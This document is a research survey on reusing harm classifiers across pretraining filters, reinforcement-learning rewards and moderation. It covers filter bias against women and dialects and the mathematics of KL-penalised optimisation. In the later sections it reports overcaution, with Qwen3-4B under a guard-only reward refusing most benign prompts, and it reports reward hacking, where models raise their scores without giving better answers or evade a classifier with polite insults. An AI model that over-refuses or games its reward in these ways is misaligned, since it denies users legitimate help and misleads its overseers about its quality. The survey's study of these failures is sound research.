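
### Perspective in 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues searched for research papers that use or study Perspective and found 241, of which 18 are critiques. They sorted the other 223 by what the researchers did with it:

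| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in tests of toxicity and hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Social science research on online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |

The review shows that researchers used Perspective both to select training data and to evaluate model output. Hartmann and colleagues add that Google and DeepMind reported filtering with it, and that Cohere reported filtering with a related method. How often both uses involved the same model is harder to tell. The four counts add up to 223, so each paper has only one label, and a team that filtered with Perspective and then evaluated with it, a circular procedure, is counted under only one use. The review also counts papers, so a small experiment counts as much as a corpus used to train a dozen models.

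Two teams that both used Perspective may have used different versions of the classifier, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every update. When researchers rescored the prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

### What large developers disclose

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company filtered the model's training data with its Moderation API and other safety classifiers to remove, among other things, hateful content and violence. In the finished product, it ran its "existing moderation classifier" on transcripts of spoken conversations and blocked the output in some high-severity categories. OpenAI built the Moderation API mainly to help developers protect their users, so a tool designed for moderation was also used to filter training data.

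OpenAI doesn't say whether both stages used the same version or threshold. Ji and colleagues listed seven categories of harm for the Moderation API in 2023, while OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13, with harassment and advice on illicit acts among the additions. OpenAI released that version seven weeks after it published the GPT-4o card, so the company probably filtered GPT-4o's training data with an older version.

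The missing threshold matters because the categories are broad. In the 2024 version, "violence" covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. A chat operator might want to know about all such content, but on the web it includes war reporting and much of history. OpenAI presumably didn't remove all of that from GPT-4o's training data, so outsiders can't tell from the category names what the filter counted as harmful. OpenAI regards the filter as an extra layer because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

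OpenAI has been more explicit about reuse from one model to the next. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the data for these two open-weight models with the filters it had used for GPT-4o, which look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, describes a classifier that Anthropic tested for the same purpose. After release, OpenAI also applies the monitoring and enforcement system for its text models to its GPT-Live models. OpenAI clearly shares its filters and its monitoring system between models, but each within a single stage.

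OpenAI's public descriptions of its pretraining filters have since become vaguer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still names the Moderation API, but for GPT-5.6 OpenAI mentions only "safety classifiers". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an EU regulatory document about its newer flagship, lists keyword rules, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) and classifiers as measures that OpenAI "may" use against illegal content. It doesn't name a classifier, guideline or threshold. OpenAI may have changed its filters or only how it describes them, but the public knows less about the filters for a 2026 model than about those for a 2024 model.

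OpenAI runs an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which takes a written policy as input along with the text to be judged. Two teams could run the same model with different policies and get opposite decisions, so shared weights are no longer proof of a shared definition of harm in every system.

Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, used its safety policy to supply the harm categories for both fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning tasks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A language model then judged whether an answer complied with a request, refused it or steered away from it, a set-up that the company calls similar to the one in its own safety evaluation. Reflection AI trained a separate safety model in this way and then transferred its behaviour to Beam. For pretraining, the company instead used more general filters for sexual or otherwise "not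 safe for work" content and for personal data, and it plans detectors for individual harms in future models.

### The cases compared

The table also includes Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba offers as a guard and whose developers used its verdicts as a reward.

| System | Stages | What the stages share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's HAP detector | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, steering of output | Weights | Proposed, with no released model named |
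| Qwen3Guard | Reinforcement learning, moderation after release | Classifier | Carried out by its developers |
| BeaverTails | Reinforcement learning, moderation | Labels | Carried out in research on Alpaca-7B |
| Detoxify and the Dolma filter | General toxicity scoring, pretraining | Jigsaw's labels | Carried out by different organisations |
| StreamGuard | Moderation | Scores from Qwen3Guard, labels from BeaverTails and three other datasets | Carried out in research |
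| Perspective | Pretraining, evaluation | Service, in changing versions | Carried out by many teams, often on different models |
| GPT-4o | Pretraining, moderation after release | Possibly the same classifier | Disclosed without versions or thresholds |
| gpt-oss | Pretraining | GPT-4o's weapons filters | Disclosed |
| Beam | Reinforcement learning, evaluation | Policy, similar judge | Disclosed |

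None of these cases proves that one definition served all three stages of a released model. IBM's proposal covers pretraining and reinforcement learning and adds output steering, but it isn't tied to a particular model. OpenAI has disclosed the first and last stages for GPT-4o but hasn't said that the Moderation API supplied a reward in between.

Companies may reuse one definition at every stage more often than published sources show, since they have little reason to disclose where an internal classifier came from. For now, the claim that one guideline applies from a model's training data through to its released product is inferred from cases of partial reuse. OpenAI could confirm or refute it for GPT-4o by naming the classifier, version and labelling guideline it used at each stage.

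## What the definition removes from pretraining data

A pretraining filter scores each sentence or document and drops those that reach a threshold. The labelling guideline affects only the scores, and the choice between filtering sentences and filtering whole documents can matter just as much. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of all sentences, scattered at random across documents of 20 sentences each. Dropping only the flagged sentences removes 1% of the text, but dropping every document that contains one removes about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Harmful sentences tend to cluster in certain documents, so the real gap is smaller, but it can still be large. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, collected Reddit documents that fail the toxicity filter for the Dolma corpus and scored each sentence with Dolma's own classifier. Of the 212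 million tokens in those documents, 97 million (46%) were in sentences that scored below 0.0001, and a filter that drops whole documents removes those too.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports to learn how developers of English language models filter their data. For ten of the models in their overview, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a filter for harmful content. Other reports describe their filters in a sentence or two. Google's report on Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" but doesn't name them. Few developers release their filtering scripts, so the researchers rebuilt seven filters they could replicate and ran them all on the same text.

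Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To see whom the filters affect, they looked up the people named in the documents in a database of 10.8 million people and sorted them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed. The figures in the conference paper match those in their earlier preprint.

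| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (mostly sexual terms) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list (mostly slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier from Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
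| Quality filter, Wikipedia as the model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText as the model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that all five harm filters systematically make women rarer in the data. This holds for the Shutterstock list, fastText and profanity-check. It is weakly supported for Perspective, where the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample. The Hatebase list removed a smaller share of Western women than of post-colonial men.

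The overall effect of the harm filters is also small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, 21.4% after the fastText filter and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list. The quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, change the balance more, and in the opposite direction. After the OpenWebText filter, women account for 24.7%.

These rates don't show how many of the removed sentences were harmful. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actor more often than any other occupation, though it isn't among the five most common occupations for that group in the unfiltered text. Some of the gap between men and women therefore comes from pornography, which many developers would want to remove. Other removals are mistakes. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, so a sentence about a wedding could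 count as hate speech.

Stranisci and colleagues later asked two linguistics students to judge 500 web sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One, flagged by the Dolma classifier, was a medical description of scraping a wart to make tiny blood clots visible. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the share of needless removals in an ordinary corpus could be much lower.

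The quality filters cannot replace a harm filter, because they increased the share of flagged sentences in the text. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the harm filters had flagged. (The 90.5% comes from the paper's table; its prose gives 93.5%.) The filter modelled on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged share by a factor of about 1.26.

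### Related labels, different removals

The definition of harm in both Perspective and the fastText classifier comes from Jigsaw's annotators, but in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Perspective flagged only 459 sentences while fastText flagged 2,649. Both flagged about 353 of the same sentences, which is 77% of Perspective's total but only 13% of fastText's. A developer who replaced fastText with Perspective would keep about 2,296 sentences that fastText would have removed.

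The number of flags explains most of this. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, so it could have matched at most 17% of fastText's flags, and a threshold below 0.8 would have produced more flags. But thresholds don't explain the 106 or so sentences that Perspective flagged and fastText let through. If the two classifiers ranked all sentences in the same order, fastText would have flagged every sentence that Perspective did.

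One likely reason is that the researchers used Perspective's score for toxicity but fastText's label for hate speech, which are different concepts. The classifiers also work differently. Whatever the causes, the two classifiers agreed less than their related training labels would suggest, and those labels did not produce a single operational definition here.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

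Developers can also filter for something much narrower than toxicity. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about weapons of mass destruction. They compared six ways to find it, from matching a list of names to "constitutional classifiers", which apply written rules about what is harmful.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the rules in its prompt reached an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94.

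Running Sonnet on an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small classifier for the whole corpus and, in one variant, added the Sonnet classifier as a second step. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. The team drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. Differences between the two therefore can't be due to a smaller corpus, as they can in some other filtering experiments.

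With the small classifier alone and a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. None of the team's tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology, showed a significant drop at that threshold. However, the unfiltered model was not far above chance, and filtering might affect a larger model with more dangerous knowledge differently.

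Adding the Sonnet step from the classifier with the best F1 slightly increased accuracy on WMDP compared with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt can't convey the definition of harm as well as labelled examples can. They didn't try the Sonnet classifier alone on the corpus, so it isn't clear which of the two is better at finding harmful web pages, but F1 on the synthetic documents was a poor basis for choosing the filter.

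### What a filtered model fails to learn

Filtering can be used to keep a model ignorant about weapons, but a model that moderates comments or turns down abusive requests has to recognise abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, as part of a study for which they trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered C4, a cleaned-up snapshot of Common Crawl, with Perspective at five thresholds. They also tested an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The last column shows how the average score on question-answering tests changed, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

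| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the developer's goals. Filtering C4 at thresholds in that range removes between 5% and 39% of the data, so two developers could follow the same advice and end up with very different corpora.

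Models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The model trained with the inverse filter did best on every recognition test. Models with less exposure to toxic text did worse even after fine-tuning on labelled examples for these tests. Developers often build guard models by fine-tuning a general language model, so a guard may be worse at recognising toxicity if that model's pretraining data went through a strict toxicity filter.

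Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score what the models wrote. The drop in toxic output is therefore a drop in text that Perspective scores as toxic, and might partly depend on its definition. They tested how well the models recognize harmful text on three datasets that define harm differently, so the decline in recognition after filtering is not just due to Perspective's definition.

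The losses in question answering are harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may have hurt the models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 filter and improved the scores. With 28 models spread over all the experiments, few runs could be repeated, so differences of less than a percentage point may be noise.

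The same study also found that in the Pile, another large corpus, books scored highest for toxicity and near the top for quality. These books include novels, which contain swearing and sex. Models trained without the books produced less toxic text, but were worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions.

Filtering can also make a model worse at the language of particular groups. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) credits a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues with finding that detoxifying training data marginalises dialects and mentions of minorities. Stranisci and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that filtering on identity markers can make a model perform worse for the community those markers identify.

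As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of the harmless text on the web was in African American English, and that a filter wrongly flagged 46.3% of it and 9.0% of the rest, the rates that Sap and colleagues found for tweets. The dialect's share would fall to about 0.6%, and a model trained on the filtered text would have much less of it to learn from. Error rates are probably lower on ordinary web pages than on tweets, so this is likely an extreme case.

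### Separating harmful text from text about harm

A page that explains how to help a suicidal friend and a page that encourages suicide use many of the same words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the usual two labels with three. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. An IBM article on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. Each page gets one of these labels in each of five categories, such as sexual content or hate and violence.

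The Microsoft team wrote these rules into a prompt for GPT-4o and used it to label three million web pages. GPT-4o labelled 3.9% of pages toxic and 10.6% topical in FineWeb, a popular pretraining corpus, and 2.1% and 6.8% in C4. If a filter removed both kinds, about three quarters of the pages it removed from either corpus would be topical, meaning text about harm. In raw Common Crawl, where 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% topical, the topical share would be just under half.

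Mendu and colleagues then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. It matched those labels with an F1 of 0.85 for toxic pages overall, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Many of its errors were pages that report on a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it, and GPT-4o tended to get these wrong too. At least for hate, then, the classifier is weakest at separating reporting from endorsement, which is what it was built to do. The team has not yet trained a language model on data filtered this way, so it is unknown whether keeping the topical pages would preserve a model's ability to recognise harm.

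Their experiments also show that a written guideline does little on its own to determine which pages are labelled toxic. On 491 pages labelled by two human experts, the same prompt reached an F1 of 0.83 with GPT-4o, 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 with Gemma 2, and 0.06 with a Llama-based version of DeepSeek's R1, because it missed 97% of the toxic pages. The team had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, which exaggerates the gap, but a developer who reused the guideline with another model would still be applying a different definition in practice.

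*Safety Pretraining* scored pages for harm on a scale of 0 to 5. Language models rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational style. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model on school maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

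| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages was less safe than the one trained on everything. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That fits what Longpre and colleagues found, but the scoring scale suggests another reason. Under the scoring instructions, a page earns 1 point for casual mentions of stressful topics and 2 for a brief, indirect mention of somebody's political or religious beliefs. The pages that score 0 therefore lack material like this as well as abuse. A filter that removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 might have had a different effect, but the experiment didn't include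 one.

Models also applied the scale differently. In an early trial, Llama 3.1 gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", while GPT-4o classed it as safe. The team chose other models for the scoring.

Rewriting can also remove facts. In one published example, the original web page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture "from a long time ago", and the published opening mentions neither the city nor the year. A model trained on this version would learn that lynching was wrong but might not learn what happened in Duluth.

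Wang and colleagues keep the original text but change what the model learns from it. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is −log p for a token to which the model assigns probability p. Their method, SLUNG, changes the loss for tokens that a classifier marks as high-risk. The masked version sets it to zero. The "unlikelihood" version replaces it with −log(1 − p), which is 0.01 when p is 1% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so training makes the token less likely. In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the context used to predict the harmless ones that follow, so the model still has to make some sense of them to predict well.

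To test this, Wang and colleagues added the Reddit documents that fail Dolma's filter to the last four billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, a small open model. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, both versions of SLUNG made the model better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones and greatly reduced how much toxic text it wrote. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, which suggests that the improvement came from the toxic ones. The unlikelihood version made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than the masked version did.

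A second experiment tested masking, which lets a model see high-risk words without training it to write them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. After ordinary training, 34.3% of its answers contained a name. After masked training, only 4.1% did, and the model wrote "she" or "he" instead. Fully correct answers also fell, from 28.2% to 20.8%, so the model lost some knowledge along with the names.

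The whole Reddit experiment depends on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, since Dolma's classifier marked the high-risk tokens, Perspective scored the model's output, and the test of recognition used Civil Comments. The results show that a model can learn to recognise what the Civil Comments raters considered toxic without writing much that Perspective flags. They don't show what happens to text that the raters or the classifier misjudged. Wang and colleagues marked whole sentences, so if the classifier flagged the post about friendships, the model would learn to predict the replies but would not learn to write the post itself.

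## What happens when the harm score becomes a reward

A pretraining filter can only remove existing text, but a harm score used as a reward in reinforcement learning changes what the language model writes. Over thousands of repetitions, training pushes the model towards whatever the classifier scores well, including text it scores well by mistake.

In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Saleh and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions and used its score as a reward for chatbots, according to *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

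### Rewards, penalties and limits

The simplest option is to use the safety score alone as the reward, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did for some prompts in training its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines. Each general prompt belonged to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and only that set's reward model scored the answer. A safe answer to a safety prompt therefore received no extra reward for being useful.

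Developers can instead subtract the harm score from a helpfulness score. The reward is then R − νC, where R is the helpfulness score, C is the harm model's score and ν is a fixed weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100 in *Safe RLHF*. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training improved one goal at the expense of the other.

Their own method sets a limit on the cost and lets the weight adjust itself. If θ stands for the language model's weights, x for a prompt and y for the model's answer, the objective is:

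maximise J_R(θ) = E[R(y, x)], subject to J_C(θ) = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

E is the average over prompts and answers, and d makes the limit stricter. The cost model is of the BeaverTails kind, with zero as the line between safe and unsafe. With d = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. To train with this limit, Dai and colleagues rewrite the problem in Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a penalty with a changing weight λ:

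min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ)]

While the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises, so harm counts for more. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness. After each step, ln λ changes by α·λ·J_C, where α sets how fast λ adjusts. With the first round's settings (λ = 1 and α = 0.01), an average cost that is 2 above the limit raises λ to about 1.02.

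Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They settled for limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. But the average can meet the limit even when some answers are bad. If nine answers cost −4 and one costs 20, the average is −1.6, which satisfies a limit of zero.

The share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged these answers under the same 14 BeaverTails categories that had produced the training labels, so the figure measures how well the model met that guideline. As in the BeaverTails experiments, the cost model was a much better source of costs than a plain safety classifier.

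OpenAI multiplies the two scores instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is h·s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with a written policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, while a refusal that offers good alternatives, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. One step earlier, a judge model uses the same policy to remove unsafe answers from the fine-tuning examples.

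### The best possible result under a KL penalty

Developers usually add another penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer before training and π(y) its probability afterwards, training maximises the following for each prompt:

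Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how much it counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in three steps:

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add the term μ(Σ π(y) − 1). Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + μ = 0.
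2. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer.
3. Taking exponentials gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a classifier flags half of a model's answers to a prompt. Flagged answers earn 0, the others earn 1, and β is 0.2. The flagged half keeps its weight of 0.5, while the other half's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, to give 74.2. Flagged answers now make up 0.5/74.7 of the total, or about 0.7%. With β = 1 they would make up 27%, and with β = 0.1 they would make up 0.005%.

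Training has multiplied the weight of every unflagged answer by the same factor of 148, so their odds relative to each other are unchanged. Suppose that 4% of the original answers were harmful in a way the guideline omits. They made up 8% of the unflagged answers before training, and they still do. But almost all answers are now unflagged, so these harmful answers have grown from 4% of all answers to 7.9%. Every flagged answer, including a harmless caption like the post about friendships, has become 148 times less likely relative to an unflagged one.

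As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. This is the original model with the flagged answers removed and the rest made proportionally more likely. In theory, then, a developer could get the same effect as a yes-or-no harm reward without training, by generating answers from the original model until one passes the classifier.

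The formula also shows how much score differences below a filter's threshold matter when the reward uses raw scores. If the reward is 1 minus the score and β is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of IBM's "very nice indeed" sentence (score 0.0003) relative to "very bad indeed" (score 0.3588) by six.

The same arithmetic magnifies bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American Language than on mainstream English, and often gave the African American Language text lower scores. If a dialect lowers an answer's reward by 0.3 points, the answer's odds fall by a factor of 4.5 at β = 0.2 and 20 at β = 0.1. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that stronger detoxification also widened the gap between how well models predicted African American English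 and white-aligned English. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) therefore proposes a toxicity reward designed to be less biased against mentions of social identities.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The derivation assumes that training can give each answer any probability. A real language model writes one token at a time and uses the same weights for every answer, so it often can't represent the ideal solution. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 if the first and last match. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one. Nine sequences earn the reward, and the easiest way to produce one reliably is to repeat a single token.

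At β = 0.2, the trained toy model writes 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, whereas the filtered model would write one of the six other valid sequences in about 49%. At β = 0.1, the trained model writes 000 in 97% of cases. Dymetman presents the general claim, that a small β favours a few easy answers, as a qualitative prediction and not a theorem. If this holds for harm rewards, training does change the odds among unflagged answers, in favour of safe answers that are easy to produce for almost any prompt, with a stock refusal as the obvious candidate.

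Developers may also use a far smaller β than the 0.2 in the example. DeepSeek reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and kept most settings for the second. At the optimum, a reward difference of 1 would then multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which no training run comes close to. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, π₀, with the latest version every 400 steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds with such resets have the same optimum as one round with β/k. In its experiments, however, resetting the reference model led to better answers than lowering β did, so the result depends on how training proceeds as well as on the optimum.

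The penalty is so weak that the number of training steps probably does more than the penalty to limit the change. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers.

Safety training might also reduce harms that it barely covers, which the formula doesn't allow for. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, yet harmful responses in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8% under the paper's staged training. But *aiXamine* (2026) found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst harm categories in its tests of safety alignment, and it compares current alignment to overfitting on familiar risks. The malware result is also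 only weak evidence about harms that a guideline leaves out altogether, because the training did include some malware and cyberattack prompts.

### Qwen3Guard as a reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a guard model supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The Qwen team took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had the model write eight answers to each. They dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because these gave the model nothing to learn from. That left about 6,700 samples for the mode in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

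The guard-only reward gave 1 to safe answers and 0 to controversial or unsafe ones. The hybrid reward used a helpfulness score from another model, WorldPM, but capped it at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 would get 3 if it was safe, −5 if it was a refusal and −10 if it was unsafe.

A model trained on Qwen3Guard's scores could learn to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes, so the team did not use it in the final evaluation. The much larger language model Qwen3-235B and the guard model WildGuard judged the answers instead.

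| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answers | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

With the guard-only reward, the model became safe by refusing nearly everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so refusing every harmful prompt and no benign ones would give a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported rate of 96.6% covers the whole set, the model refused at least 64% of the benign prompts.

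Under a safety reward, the ideal optimum would leave the model's answers to benign prompts about as likely as they were before training, because presumably almost all of them were already safe. But the training prompts were all harmful, and refusing them reliably earned the full reward. The model evidently learned to refuse in general, much as the toy model learned to repeat a token.

The hybrid reward produced a model that was safer and refused less often than the original, though the size of the safety gain depended on the judge. Unsafe answers fell from 52.5% to 13.5% when judged by Qwen3-235B, a reduction of about three quarters, and from 35.3% to 1.9% when judged by WildGuard, a reduction of 95%. Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge, although one might expect it to be more lenient because it had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

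Some of the remaining 13.5% may be controversial answers. The hybrid reward formula penalises "unsafe" answers, but the report doesn't make clear whether these include controversial ones. If they don't, the guard-only run used a stricter operational definition of harm than the hybrid run, even though both used the same classifier.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Even without mass refusals, a model can keep improving its score after its answers have stopped getting better, which researchers call over-optimisation. In the standard experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point, and eventually fell.

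Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises log M only from 8.0 to 12.6, and the achievable improvement by about 25%.

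In these experiments the gold model is correct by definition, so the proxy can be wrong only by learning the gold model's preferences imperfectly. A harm classifier can likewise learn its annotators' judgments imperfectly, but the guideline they followed can also be too narrow. More labels under the same guideline would help the classifier match the annotators' judgments more closely, but it would still miss the harms they weren't asked about.

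*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. A classifier that rates everything 0.1 too harmful therefore still works as a reward, though it would disrupt a filter with a fixed threshold. Errors do damage to a reward when they favour some kinds of answer over others. For example, if a classifier relies on swear words to detect harm, training can teach a model to be insulting in polite language.

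*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how quickly such errors can degrade a model, although it studies legal reasoning, not harm. The reward rose during training, while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Much of the damage came early, with accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples falling from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, so a KL limit would have had to be very tight to prevent this.

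Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model every round. Its accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, probably because the language model's answers had become harder to judge and the team had added adversarial prompts.

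Another approach is to avoid maximising the score. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence of the pretraining text, depending on a classifier's score. The model learns from all the text, and users then prompt it with the "good" marker. Average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. The researchers hypothesise that such a model is less likely to exploit a classifier's mistakes, because it imitates text that scored well enough instead of seeking the highest score. Their toxicity figures come from the same classifier that chose the markers.

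### Helpfulness terms and additional judges

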